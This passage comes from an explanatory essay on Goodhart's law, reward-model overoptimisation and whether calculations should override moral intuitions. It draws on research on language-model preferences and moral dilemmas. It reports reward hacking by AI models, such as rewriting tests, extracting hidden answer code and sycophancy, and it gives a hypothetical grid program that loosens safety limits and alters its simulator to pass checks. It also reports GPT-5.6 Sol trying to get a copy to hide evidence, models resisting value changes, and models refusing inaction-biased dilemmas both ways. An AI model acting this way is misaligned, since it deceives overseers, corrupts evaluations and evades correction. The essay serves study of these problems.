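Most of the theorems describe a machine that maximises a fixed measure. Current AI systems do not fit this description well. Developers usually train a model against a measure for a limited time, penalise it for straying from an earlier version and then stop changing it. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a model is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it may behave as if it were.

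Maier and colleagues give further reasons why a trained model never fully achieves its training objective. The model has a limited range of possible behaviour, it learns from a finite sample of situations, and training stops before finding the best settings. They treat these failures as another source of error, because the model may end up pursuing something its developers never specified. That concern is fair, but the same failures also weaken the link between the theorems and real systems. If training doesn't produce a machine that maximises its measure, we can't use a theorem about what happens at the maximum to predict what that machine will do.

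However, a machine can do harm without reaching the maximum. In the two-good example, true value falls below its starting level once *x* passes 9. Marklund and colleagues imagine a program that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer power cuts. Most cuts are precautions that follow a sensor warning, so the program relaxes the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The program needs only modest ability and access to the right files to do this.

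Developers partly control whether the measure stays fixed, because they regularly retrain models and correct faults they notice. The theorems about fixed measures are therefore too pessimistic for systems that people can inspect and switch off. Cross and colleagues fear that a powerful maximiser would try to prevent such corrections, because changing its measure would lower its score on the current one. If so, the assumption of a fixed measure would become more accurate as systems became more capable.

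### Human values against one another

According to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, two measures may agree in familiar cases but differ so much across a much larger space of possibilities that the best state by one is no better than a random state by the other. This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith draws the awkward consequence that, because any two people have slightly different values, each should expect a future optimised by the other to be almost worthless.

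Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of one blissful experience, an outcome Yudkowsky regards as the loss of nearly everything. Negative utilitarians, who want only to eliminate suffering, agree with classical utilitarians about most ordinary decisions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through several stations before they separate. Taken to its limit, this argument implies that people are dangerous even to their own past selves, since reading a book can change what someone values.

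He does not accept this conclusion. He expects that a great many people would create a far better future than a machine with arbitrary goals, and he thinks the argument's assumptions are open to question. One reader of his essay pointed out that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, and concluded that something must be wrong with the argument.

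Suppose 10 units of resources are to be divided between two goods, *x* and *y*. If Ann's values are 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln *y* and Ben's are 0.4 ln *x* + 0.6 ln *y*, Ann would choose (6, 4) and Ben (4, 6). Letting Ben decide is as bad for Ann as losing about 8% of the resources and then choosing for herself. If their values are instead 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* and 0.4*x* + 0.6*y*, each puts everything into one good, and Ann gets 4 points under Ben's choice instead of 6. If she cares only about *x* and he only about *y*, she gets nothing she values. The example suggests that small differences in values do little damage when both people want some of everything and value each extra unit of a good less as they get more of it. Values with no such limits are much more dangerous to everyone else, whether a person or a machine holds them.

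Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining one agent with complete control. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions prevent anyone from optimising the world alone. He adds that a balance of power is not enough, since people with no power would fare badly among many machines indifferent to them.

### Whether numbers are to blame

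All these theorems represent true value as a number. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the person a utility function, Skalse and colleagues use a reward function, and Cross and colleagues assign a value to every state. If the machine had that function, maximising it would by definition produce the best possible result. The theorems therefore cannot show that value has no numerical form, and they don't support the view that some goods have no exchange rate. Maier and colleagues hold that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function, but they base this on experiments about people's choices, not on Goodhart's law.

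Judging by feeling instead of numbers has the same problem, because a feeling that a cause is worthy is also an imperfect guide to how much good it does. A fundraiser who tested thousands of appeals and kept the most moving one would find the best photograph rather than the best charity. Giving up numbers would also rule out the remedy for the optimiser's curse, which is a calculation.

The results do count against combining an imperfect measure with a very wide search and no means of correction. This explains how Yudkowsky can recommend a count of lives to people and forbid it to machines. The rescuer in his example has only two plans, and neither came from a search for the highest count. A machine that could consider every possible plan might find that it could save the most lives by locking everyone indoors or keeping people unconscious on life support. But the difference is one of degree.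 People can also compare more options than their figures can reliably rank, as donors do when they trust the top of a long list of estimates.

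## How trained AI systems treat proxy goals and moral trade-offs

No existing AI system exactly fits the theorems about proxies, but developers train language models to score well on measures learned from people's choices, and researchers have recorded what happens when this training goes too far. Researchers have also given trained models moral choices like the ones Yudkowsky gave his readers.

### How a reward model learns

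A language model starts by learning to predict text, which does not make it helpful. Most developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the ones people picked come out higher. The scores usually follow a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

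P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead for A predicts that 73% of people will prefer it, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour.

The score reflects how many people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. If 99% of people find one answer very slightly clearer than another, it leads by 4.6 points. If 60% prefer an answer that the other 40% consider dangerous, that answer still leads by 0.4 points. Much of what people care about is lost before anyone maximises the score.

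*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, describes two common variants of training with human judges. One replaces the judges with another AI model. The other uses automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. All three methods train the language model on a proxy, and reward hacking means raising the score on that proxy in ways that fail to serve its purpose or work against it.

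### The rise and fall of the true score

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know an answer's true value as well as its proxy score. Paying people to judge answers throughout training would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model instead. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and its score, called the gold score, stood in for the true value. The researchers had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those judgements.

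The team then optimised a language model against the small reward models in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

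Gain in gold score = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original behaviour and the optimised behaviour. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Picking from a list is a gentle way to optimise, so in this example the gold score would return to its starting level only when *d* reached 5, after a choice among about 200 billion answers.

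Gao and colleagues proposed the curve after choosing among up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results of choosing among up to 60,000. Random error alone would only have slowed the rise. They think the fall comes mainly from the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a measure fails on unusual cases. A reward model might learn from ordinary examples that longer answers are better, then keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

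Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A language model five times as large reached its peak gold score at almost the same point, but the team tried only two sizes. Penalising the model for straying from its original behaviour had a similar effect to stopping optimisation early.

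The experiment's main limitation is that the "true" score came from another reward model, called the gold model. If the gold model and the proxies share a fault, such as giving high scores to confident mistakes, answers that exploit the fault count as successes. Gao and colleagues also point out a gap between what people choose and what they want. In one earlier project, people rewarded a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. The experiment's curves don't measure this second gap, so they may understate the problem.

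A follow-up asks how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in the gold score grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Extra data helps, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, a developer limited by data would have to quadruple log *M* to double the gain, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula fits the experiments closely, but the gold score is again a model's estimate.

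### What current models do to raise their scores

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the model exploits:

| What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features that people tend to like | Padding an answer or agreeing with the user |
| A check that looks only at the result | Guessing the answer and inventing the reasoning |
| Weaknesses of the judge | Adding text that makes an AI judge approve |
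| The testing environment | Rewriting a software test so that it always passes |

Padding is the best-documented case. In research that the survey describes, answers grew longer as training continued, and length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement. Some of the survey's evidence suggests that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, gets worse in larger models. Larger models have more factual knowledge, but they are also better at inferring what the user already believes.

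The survey attributes all this to compressing complicated human aims into one score. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a valid proof and an invented argument that reach the same correct answer. Yudkowsky's critics make this complaint about counting lives, and here it describes an ordinary engineering problem. However, Wang and colleagues go too far when they call the eventual drop in quality "a structural guarantee". The experiments show a drop when optimisation continues past a certain point, and developers who know where that point is can stop before it.

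Reward hacking also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. In June METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts:

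| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. The usual rule also has a weakness, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. METR says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol does not have a fixed cheating rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

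### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Reward models are measures that developers chose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether trained language models also have utility functions that nobody chose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models, which had to reply "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model preferred each outcome.

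They then looked for numbers that would reproduce those choices. Each outcome received an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², with the probability of preferring *x* to *y* given by:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ turns the gap into a probability, so a gap of zero gives 50% and a large gap gives almost 100%. The numbers fitted larger models' choices better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples the team sampled, and their choices among gambles came closer to expected utility. When the largest models could answer freely instead of choosing A or B, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

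To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people and fitted a curve for each country:

Utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. Pakistani lives ranked highest among Pakistani, Chinese and American lives, and American lives ranked lowest. The model's own well-being also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny preferring one nationality to another.

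On a logarithmic curve like this one, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. A model that maximised expected utility on this curve would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin toss that saves either 10 or 1,000, although the toss saves 505 on average. If GPT-4o has a utility function for lives, it resembles the human pattern of diminishing concern more than Yudkowsky's rule that every life counts the same.

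A flat curve also makes exchange rates look extreme. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^((difference in *b*) ÷ *a*). A difference of 0.23 in *b* gives a rate of 1.26 to 1 when *a* is 1, but 10 to 1 when *a* is 0.1. A slight preference for one nationality can therefore produce a large ratio if the number of people has little effect on the model's preferences. Calling this a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one assumes that the model would act on the curve, but the experiment tested only which state of the world it preferred.

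### Preferences that change with the wording

The forced choice also makes it hard to tell indifference from a habit of picking the first option. A model that considers all lives equal can show this only by choosing each side equally often. To allow for that, the team shows each pair in both orders. If a model always picks the first option, the two orders cancel out and the result is 50%, which the team interprets as indifference. But such a model has not judged the two outcomes equal, and may not have compared them at all.

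Several studies have found that such details matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about the morality of language models do not hold up. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) collected 39,975 ethical decisions, asking about each scenario in several logically equivalent forms and repeating each form 30 times. The average instability was well above the smallest effect the audit could reliably detect. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), an equivalent rewording raised the share of answers choosing one of two options from 4.3% to 68.8%.

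The language of the question can also affect a model's answer. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money would make up for an inconvenience. Two models that had accepted between €1 and €10 in English refused anything under €1,000 in Chinese. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages, and between two and six answers flipped. But its main comparison between models came out the same way in both languages, so rankings of models may be more reliable than exact numbers.

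Language models also show the framing effect behind Yudkowsky's choice between 400 and 500 lives. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models the same odds, described as gains or as losses, and the wording affected the advice of all seven. The shift was just as large when the researchers used conversational paraphrases instead of fixed templates, and it was larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

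Some choices are more stable. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five models rewrite its questions for clarity and found that answers to practical scenarios hardly changed, while models' statements about their own values changed moderately. Rewording is a weaker test than turning a gain into a loss, but the result suggests that models do not answer at random.

None of these studies recalculated the exchange rates between lives, so they do not show how much GPT-4o's ten-to-one figure would change if the question were asked in a different form. They do give good reason to distrust an exact ratio based on only one form. They cast less doubt on the finding that larger models make more consistent choices, although a model can be consistent within one format and give different answers in another.

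### A preference for doing nothing

People often judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models usually recommended inaction, and their bias towards it was stronger than the participants'.

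A second study with 474 people found the same omission bias. It also found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no", so their advice reversed when the question was phrased the opposite way. A third study, with 491 people, found both patterns in everyday dilemmas from the forum site Reddit. Cheung and colleagues then compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are now old.

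Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend who could kill it painlessly is waiting for the driver's permission. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second. The rate of answering "no" to both questions ranged from 6.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for its smaller Gemma 3 12B.

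In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had the lower rate of double refusals. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the rate fell from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. But a low rate does not guarantee consistency, as Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both questions in 22.7% of pairs, choosing to intervene whatever the result. The scenarios were also unusually difficult, because the team kept only those on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. Double refusals averaged about 30% on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random selection from the full pool.

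Calling this pattern a bias assumes that only the outcome matters. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to allow one could refuse both times on principle, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that acting is better than doing nothing. The tendency to say "no" is harder to defend, because no moral theory makes the right act depend on which way round the question is asked. Asking models to state a general principle before answering reduced double refusals on average. Asking them for a tentative answer and then an argument against it increased double refusals, perhaps because the first answer was often the cautious one.

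### Pulling the lever and pushing the man

Other models much more readily accept sacrificing some people to save others. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models from 2024 for advice 1,000 times on each of two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path.

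| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, which may explain why it counted lives more often. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A third of o1-mini's replies to the footbridge question gave no advice, and about two-thirds of its clear answers favored pushing the man.

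Discussion can have a similar effect. In "Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One" (2025), Anita Keshmirian and colleagues asked six models to judge dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three. After discussion, all six rated it more acceptable to harm one person directly to benefit others. Human groups show the same shift, but apparently because people pay more attention to outcomes when in groups, whereas some of the models became less sensitive to moral rules. Replacing one AI adviser with a committee may therefore change the advice as well as check it.

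### What developers tell their models to value

Developers try to shape these choices with written descriptions of how a model should behave. None of the major documents tells the model to maximise a total. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It argues that a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this is no use to the person asking, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

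The constitution makes exceptions for a few acts that Claude must never perform, such as helping to build biological weapons. Claude is not supposed to weigh these prohibitions against other benefits, however convincing the argument. The prohibitions limit Claude's own actions without giving it a goal to pursue, so it must not help with an attack but does not have to do everything possible to prevent attacks by others. A model can always obey every prohibition at once by refusing to act. Someone who adds up harms would see this as a form of omission bias, deliberately built into the most serious cases.

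OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI sets some rules that nobody can override. Instructions from companies that build products with the model come next, followed by instructions from users. Many other passages are defaults that companies or users can change. In revisions from 2025, OpenAI also instructs the model not to adopt goals of its own, including enforcing morality. This guards against the outcome Yudkowsky fears in a different way from Anthropic's approach, because a model that follows instructions isn't trying to maximise total human welfare.

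Both documents describe what developers want, but training still has to produce it. If developers use a reward model or an AI judge to decide whether an answer fits the document, they are again relying on a proxy. Even if the document describes good judgement carefully, the judge could rate answers as wiser because they are longer.

### Understanding values and acting on them

Language models pose a challenge to Yudkowsky's argument. He said that nobody could write down the long function that describes human values, but models trained on human writing seem to have learned much of it. Few people now expect a chatbot to suggest wiring up everyone's pleasure centres when asked to make people happy. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. If so, developers could use such a model's judgement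 as their measure instead of writing the function by hand.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values but pursue something else. A con artist may likewise know what his victims want better than their friends do. A model learns what people value because this helps it predict text, but further training may still reward it for something different.

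The evidence on reward hacking supports the distinction between what models understand and how they behave. Some research reviewed by Wang and colleagues found that models suppressed facts they knew so that they could agree with a user. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These attempts are hard to explain unless the model could in some sense predict that people would object. But the gap between understanding and behaviour is only partial. Cheung and colleagues found models more altruistic than people, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models strongly disliked outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force.

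The reply does not fully answer Barnett, who also proposed using the model's understanding as the measure. But reward models are also trained to judge ordinary answers, and in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, they were useful guides only until the search moved too far from their training examples. A better reward model would delay that failure but might not prevent it.

The trends also don't give a clear forecast for far more capable systems. Larger models give fewer double refusals and make more consistent choices, but some studies find them more sycophantic. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were less willing to have their values changed. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models they tested were too weak to do. The worst result in their experiment was bad text, whereas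 Yudkowsky's argument concerns a system that could carry out its plans against human resistance.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, because this suggested that they would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less. Such a model might have better values, or it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release cannot determine which is true without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

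## Whether a calculation should override a strong moral intuition

In the fifth step of the procedure, when a total conflicts with a strong feeling that an act is wrong, the person calculating is supposed to follow the total and treat the feeling as an error. The step treats such feelings much like the tendency of many language models to answer "no" to a moral question even when the question is reversed, a habit that shows no moral insight. Following the total is reasonable only if the calculation deserves more trust than the feeling.

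### Gowder's objection

Paul Gowder objected that the case for multiplying rests on intuitions too. To accept it, a person must already believe that harms to different people add up, that all pains belong on one scale, and that one ought to choose the world with the smaller total. Gowder said philosophers fiercely dispute all three. The spectrum argument from torture to dust specks uses more modest premises, but they are also intuitions. Someone who refuses to have a person tortured to prevent dust specks is relying on an intuition as well, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to prefer his own intuitions.

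*The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* uses the word "intuition" very broadly. It includes even the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A, then B", which still seems right after people have formalised it and examined where it leads. People also have intuitions about how to settle conflicts between other intuitions, and the essay argues that someone who never used these to correct judgements about particular cases would end up with circular preferences.

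He thinks intuitions about which goals to pursue are open to argument, but those about how to reach a goal are "frankly messed up". His main example is scope neglect, but calling that a mistake already assumes that value should rise with the numbers.

Contradictions provide better evidence. If a person's choice between two rescue plans reverses when the wording changes, one of the two choices must be wrong, whatever moral theory is true. But a person who refuses to allow the torture however the question is worded isn't contradicting themselves in this way. To show that the refusal is mistaken, Yudkowsky has to show that it conflicts with something else the person believes, and that they should give up the refusal rather than the other belief.

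### Working back and forth

The American philosopher John Rawls called a similar procedure reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Voorhoeve's *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (2009) describes it as working back and forth between judgements about cases and the principles that seem to govern them, revising either where necessary. The process ends when the judgements and principles are consistent and some of them support or explain others. Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgements, those made calmly, confidently and without a personal stake.

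Someone who believes in always saving the greater number may also think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. They might add the exception that nobody may use a person's body as a means of saving others. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a case that tests this exception, in which a side track loops back towards the five. Diverting the trolley onto it saves them only because the trolley hits a heavy man on the loop and stops. Many people think diverting the trolley is permissible, although this uses the man's body just as the push from the footbridge does. The person must then narrow the exception, condemn diverting the trolley or reconsider the footbridge case.

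Reflective equilibrium doesn't determine whether a calculation should override a strong moral intuition. A commenter on the forum thread *Effective altruism and reflective equilibrium* complains that the method only requires people to give some weight to both principles and cases. The commenter is right, which is why Yudkowsky and Gowder could both claim to be following it.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks reflective equilibrium gives common opinion too much weight. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), he argues that many moral intuitions come from mental short cuts and that we should not test moral theories against them. But in 1979 Norman Daniels described a wider version of reflective equilibrium, in which people also take account of scientific and philosophical theories. Evidence that a judgement comes from an unreliable source would then be a reason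 to revise it, so Singer's proposal fits this version if he has such evidence.

### What the brain scans measured

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) draws partly on research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. Some mentioned inbreeding until they remembered the contraception, and some mentioned harm to the couple until they remembered there was none. Many ended by saying they just knew it was wrong. The psychologist Joshua Greene compares this with an experiment in which people favoured items on the right-hand side of a display and invented other reasons for their choices.

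Greene's experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. In a study published in 2001, two groups of nine people judged about 60 dilemmas inside a scanner. Dilemmas like the footbridge, in which someone directly inflicts serious harm on a particular person, produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than dilemmas like the ordinary trolley problem. Participants who approved of such harm also seemed to take longer to answer, as if they first had to overcome a reaction.

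In a later experiment, people performed a second task while making moral judgements. The task slowed approvals of harmful sacrifices by about three quarters of a second but did not slow refusals, and about as many people approved as without it. Greene concluded that fast emotional processes drive judgements against harming one person to help others, that slower reasoning drives judgements in favour of the best outcome, and that the two compete.

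The evidence for this theory is mixed. Brain regions associated with emotion also do other things, so activity there doesn't prove that emotion caused a judgement. In 2009 another team reanalysed the response times from the first study and found that the delay disappeared when they excluded a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone immediately rejected the harmful act.

Greene's labels also make the division look neater than it is. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that nearly all deontologists allow a driver to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Greene nevertheless counts permitting the turn as a characteristically consequentialist judgement, because a simple consequentialist principle supports it.

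Singer's moral argument relies on evolution. For most of human history people could kill only by physical violence, so they may have evolved an aversion to it that using a railway switch does not trigger. In *Should We Trust Our Moral Intuitions?*, Singer (2007) says that the age of a method of killing has "no ethical significance", and that one death is a lesser tragedy than five however the deaths are caused. He argues that if our aversion to pushing the man is only left over from evolution, it gives us no reason to reject a theory that recommends pushing him.

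### Berker's reply

The New York Sun's *Putting Practice Into Ethics*, which reports this research favourably, accepts David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts alone. Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, asks where the "ought" in the argument comes from and finds only two possibilities.

Singer and Greene might say that deontological judgements are unreliable because they are emotional or because they evolved. Berker considers this a bad inference. An emotional reaction can be accurate, as when a parent senses that something is wrong with a child. And evolution explains why people think pain is bad at least as well as it explains why they object to pushing one person to their death to save several others, yet utilitarians can hardly give up the belief that pain is bad.

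Alternatively, they might say that these judgements respond to something morally irrelevant, such as how close the killer stands to the victim. That is a better argument, but its premise is itself a moral intuition. Anyone who accepts the premise can draw the conclusion by comparing the two cases, without brain scans, which would not change the mind of someone who rejects it.

Singer can answer part of this. He argues that natural selection favours concern for relatives, for people who return favours and sometimes for one's own small group, but not concern for strangers merely because they are human. Evolution therefore doesn't easily explain away the belief that strangers count equally. This helps utilitarians defend impartiality, but not the claim that only the total matters, since a deontologist can also believe that everyone has the same rights.

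Experiments can still reveal what people are responding to. In 2009 Greene and colleagues varied how the man falls from the footbridge. Only 31% of participants approved of pushing him by hand, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. Suppose someone thought they objected to using a man's body to stop the trolley, but found that they no longer objected when the trapdoor was used. They would have reason, by their own standards, to doubt the objection. Discovering this takes a questionnaire rather than a brain scan, though Berker himself accepts that neuroscience may influence moral conclusions indirectly.

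Physical contact can't be the whole explanation. Bioethics Today's *In Defense of Intuition* describes how the philosopher Peter Railton asked people whether they would trust a friend more or less after the friend acted in various dilemmas. Diverting the trolley made little difference, and pushing the man off the bridge reduced trust. Trust also fell when the friend beckoned a man into the trolley's path without touching him. But it rose when the friend pushed a man onto a suicide bomber on a bus. Railton thinks people judge an act by imagining what sort of person would do it.

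That would make the feeling a reasonable guide to ordinary life, where pushing a stranger off a bridge does not usually save five others. It might still mislead in a thought experiment that guarantees the rescue. Greene (2017), who largely agrees with Railton, says that intuitions about such artificial cases may be "right answers to the wrong questions". On this account, the feeling against pushing deserves more trust in a similar real situation than in the thought experiment.

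### Who would push the man

Approving of the push may not be a sign of careful moral reasoning or of unusual concern for the greater good. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro tested 208 students in 2011 and found that those who more often approved of sacrificing one person to save others scored higher for psychopathic traits, willingness to manipulate people and a sense that life is meaningless. They warned researchers against treating such answers as a mark of good moral judgement, but did not conclude that utilitarianism is false.

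In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues reported four studies comparing people's answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people for the general good with other utilitarian attitudes. In one, people who approved of more sacrifices gave less money to charity, identified less with humanity as a whole and were more likely to think it rational to pursue their own interests. In two others, approving of sacrifices was not linked to believing that people should make sacrifices to help distant strangers. So in 2018 Kahane and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures willingness to harm some people for the general good separately from impartial concern for everyone. Among ordinary people, the two are only weakly related.

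A person may approve of the push because they care about the five or because they don't much mind killing the one. Paul Conway and colleagues, including Greene, tried to separate these motives in 2018 by adding dilemmas in which the harm would not produce a better result. They found that antisocial people mainly had a weaker aversion to causing harm, and that people more concerned with outcomes tended to have stronger moral commitments.

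A callous person can reach a correct answer, so none of this settles whether pushing is right. But it is hard to reconcile with defending the calculation by appealing to the character or thoughtfulness of people who agree with it.

### How many counterexamples a true principle should have

Bentham's Bulldog offers an argument for trusting principles over intuitions about cases that doesn't rely on psychology. If people's intuitions about cases are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers 100 cases will seem wrong in about ten of them. Even the law that contradictions can't be true has apparent counterexamples, so we should expect utilitarianism to seem monstrous in some cases even if it is true.

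The argument omits the comparison with a false principle. If a principle gives the wrong answer in 20 of the 100 cases, people will notice 18 of those errors. They will also wrongly object in eight of the remaining 80:

| Cases in which the principle is really wrong | Cases in which it seems wrong, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.9 + 9.9 = 10.8 |
| 20 | 18 + 8 = 26 |

Apparent counterexamples therefore remain evidence against a principle. If the errors are independent, the count for a true principle will usually fall within about six of the average, so 26 would be very hard to explain by error alone. Even one case is informative if we pick it at random, because it has a 10% chance of seeming wrong when the principle is true and a 26% chance when the principle is false in 20 cases. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely should lower their confidence in the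 principle from 50% to 28% if that case seems wrong.

Philosophers testing a moral principle usually search for the case that looks worst for it rather than picking cases at random. Among 100 cases, they are almost certain to find at least one apparent counterexample, even if the principle is true. Bentham's Bulldog is right that a single case found this way proves little.

The middle row of the table is less favorable to the utilitarian. A principle with exactly one real exception produces almost the same count as a true one, so a low count can't rule out that a very unusual case, such as the choice between torture and dust specks, is the exception.

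Some intuitions are also more reliable than others. If people's strongest judgements are right 99.9% of the time, a true principle that covers 100 such judgements has less than a 10% chance of conflicting with any of them, so even one conflict would be serious.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that nobody would expect a true judgement about a case to conflict with a plausible principle. But several plausible principles may apply to the same case, such as ones about rights, promises, fairness and the total good. If one of ten such principles is false, a true judgement may well conflict with it. A broad principle is also a riskier claim than a judgement about a single case, because it has to be right in every case it covers.

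The simple count assumes that people's errors are independent. In *Heuristics*, the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023) argues that many apparent counterexamples in philosophy come from mental rules of thumb that nearly everyone shares. Suppose 30 of the 100 cases involve violence at close range, and there is a one-in-three chance that a shared bias makes people misjudge all 30. If they make no other mistakes, they are still right 90% of the time on average. But a true principle would then have either no apparent counterexamples or 30, so finding 30 is no longer strong evidence against it.

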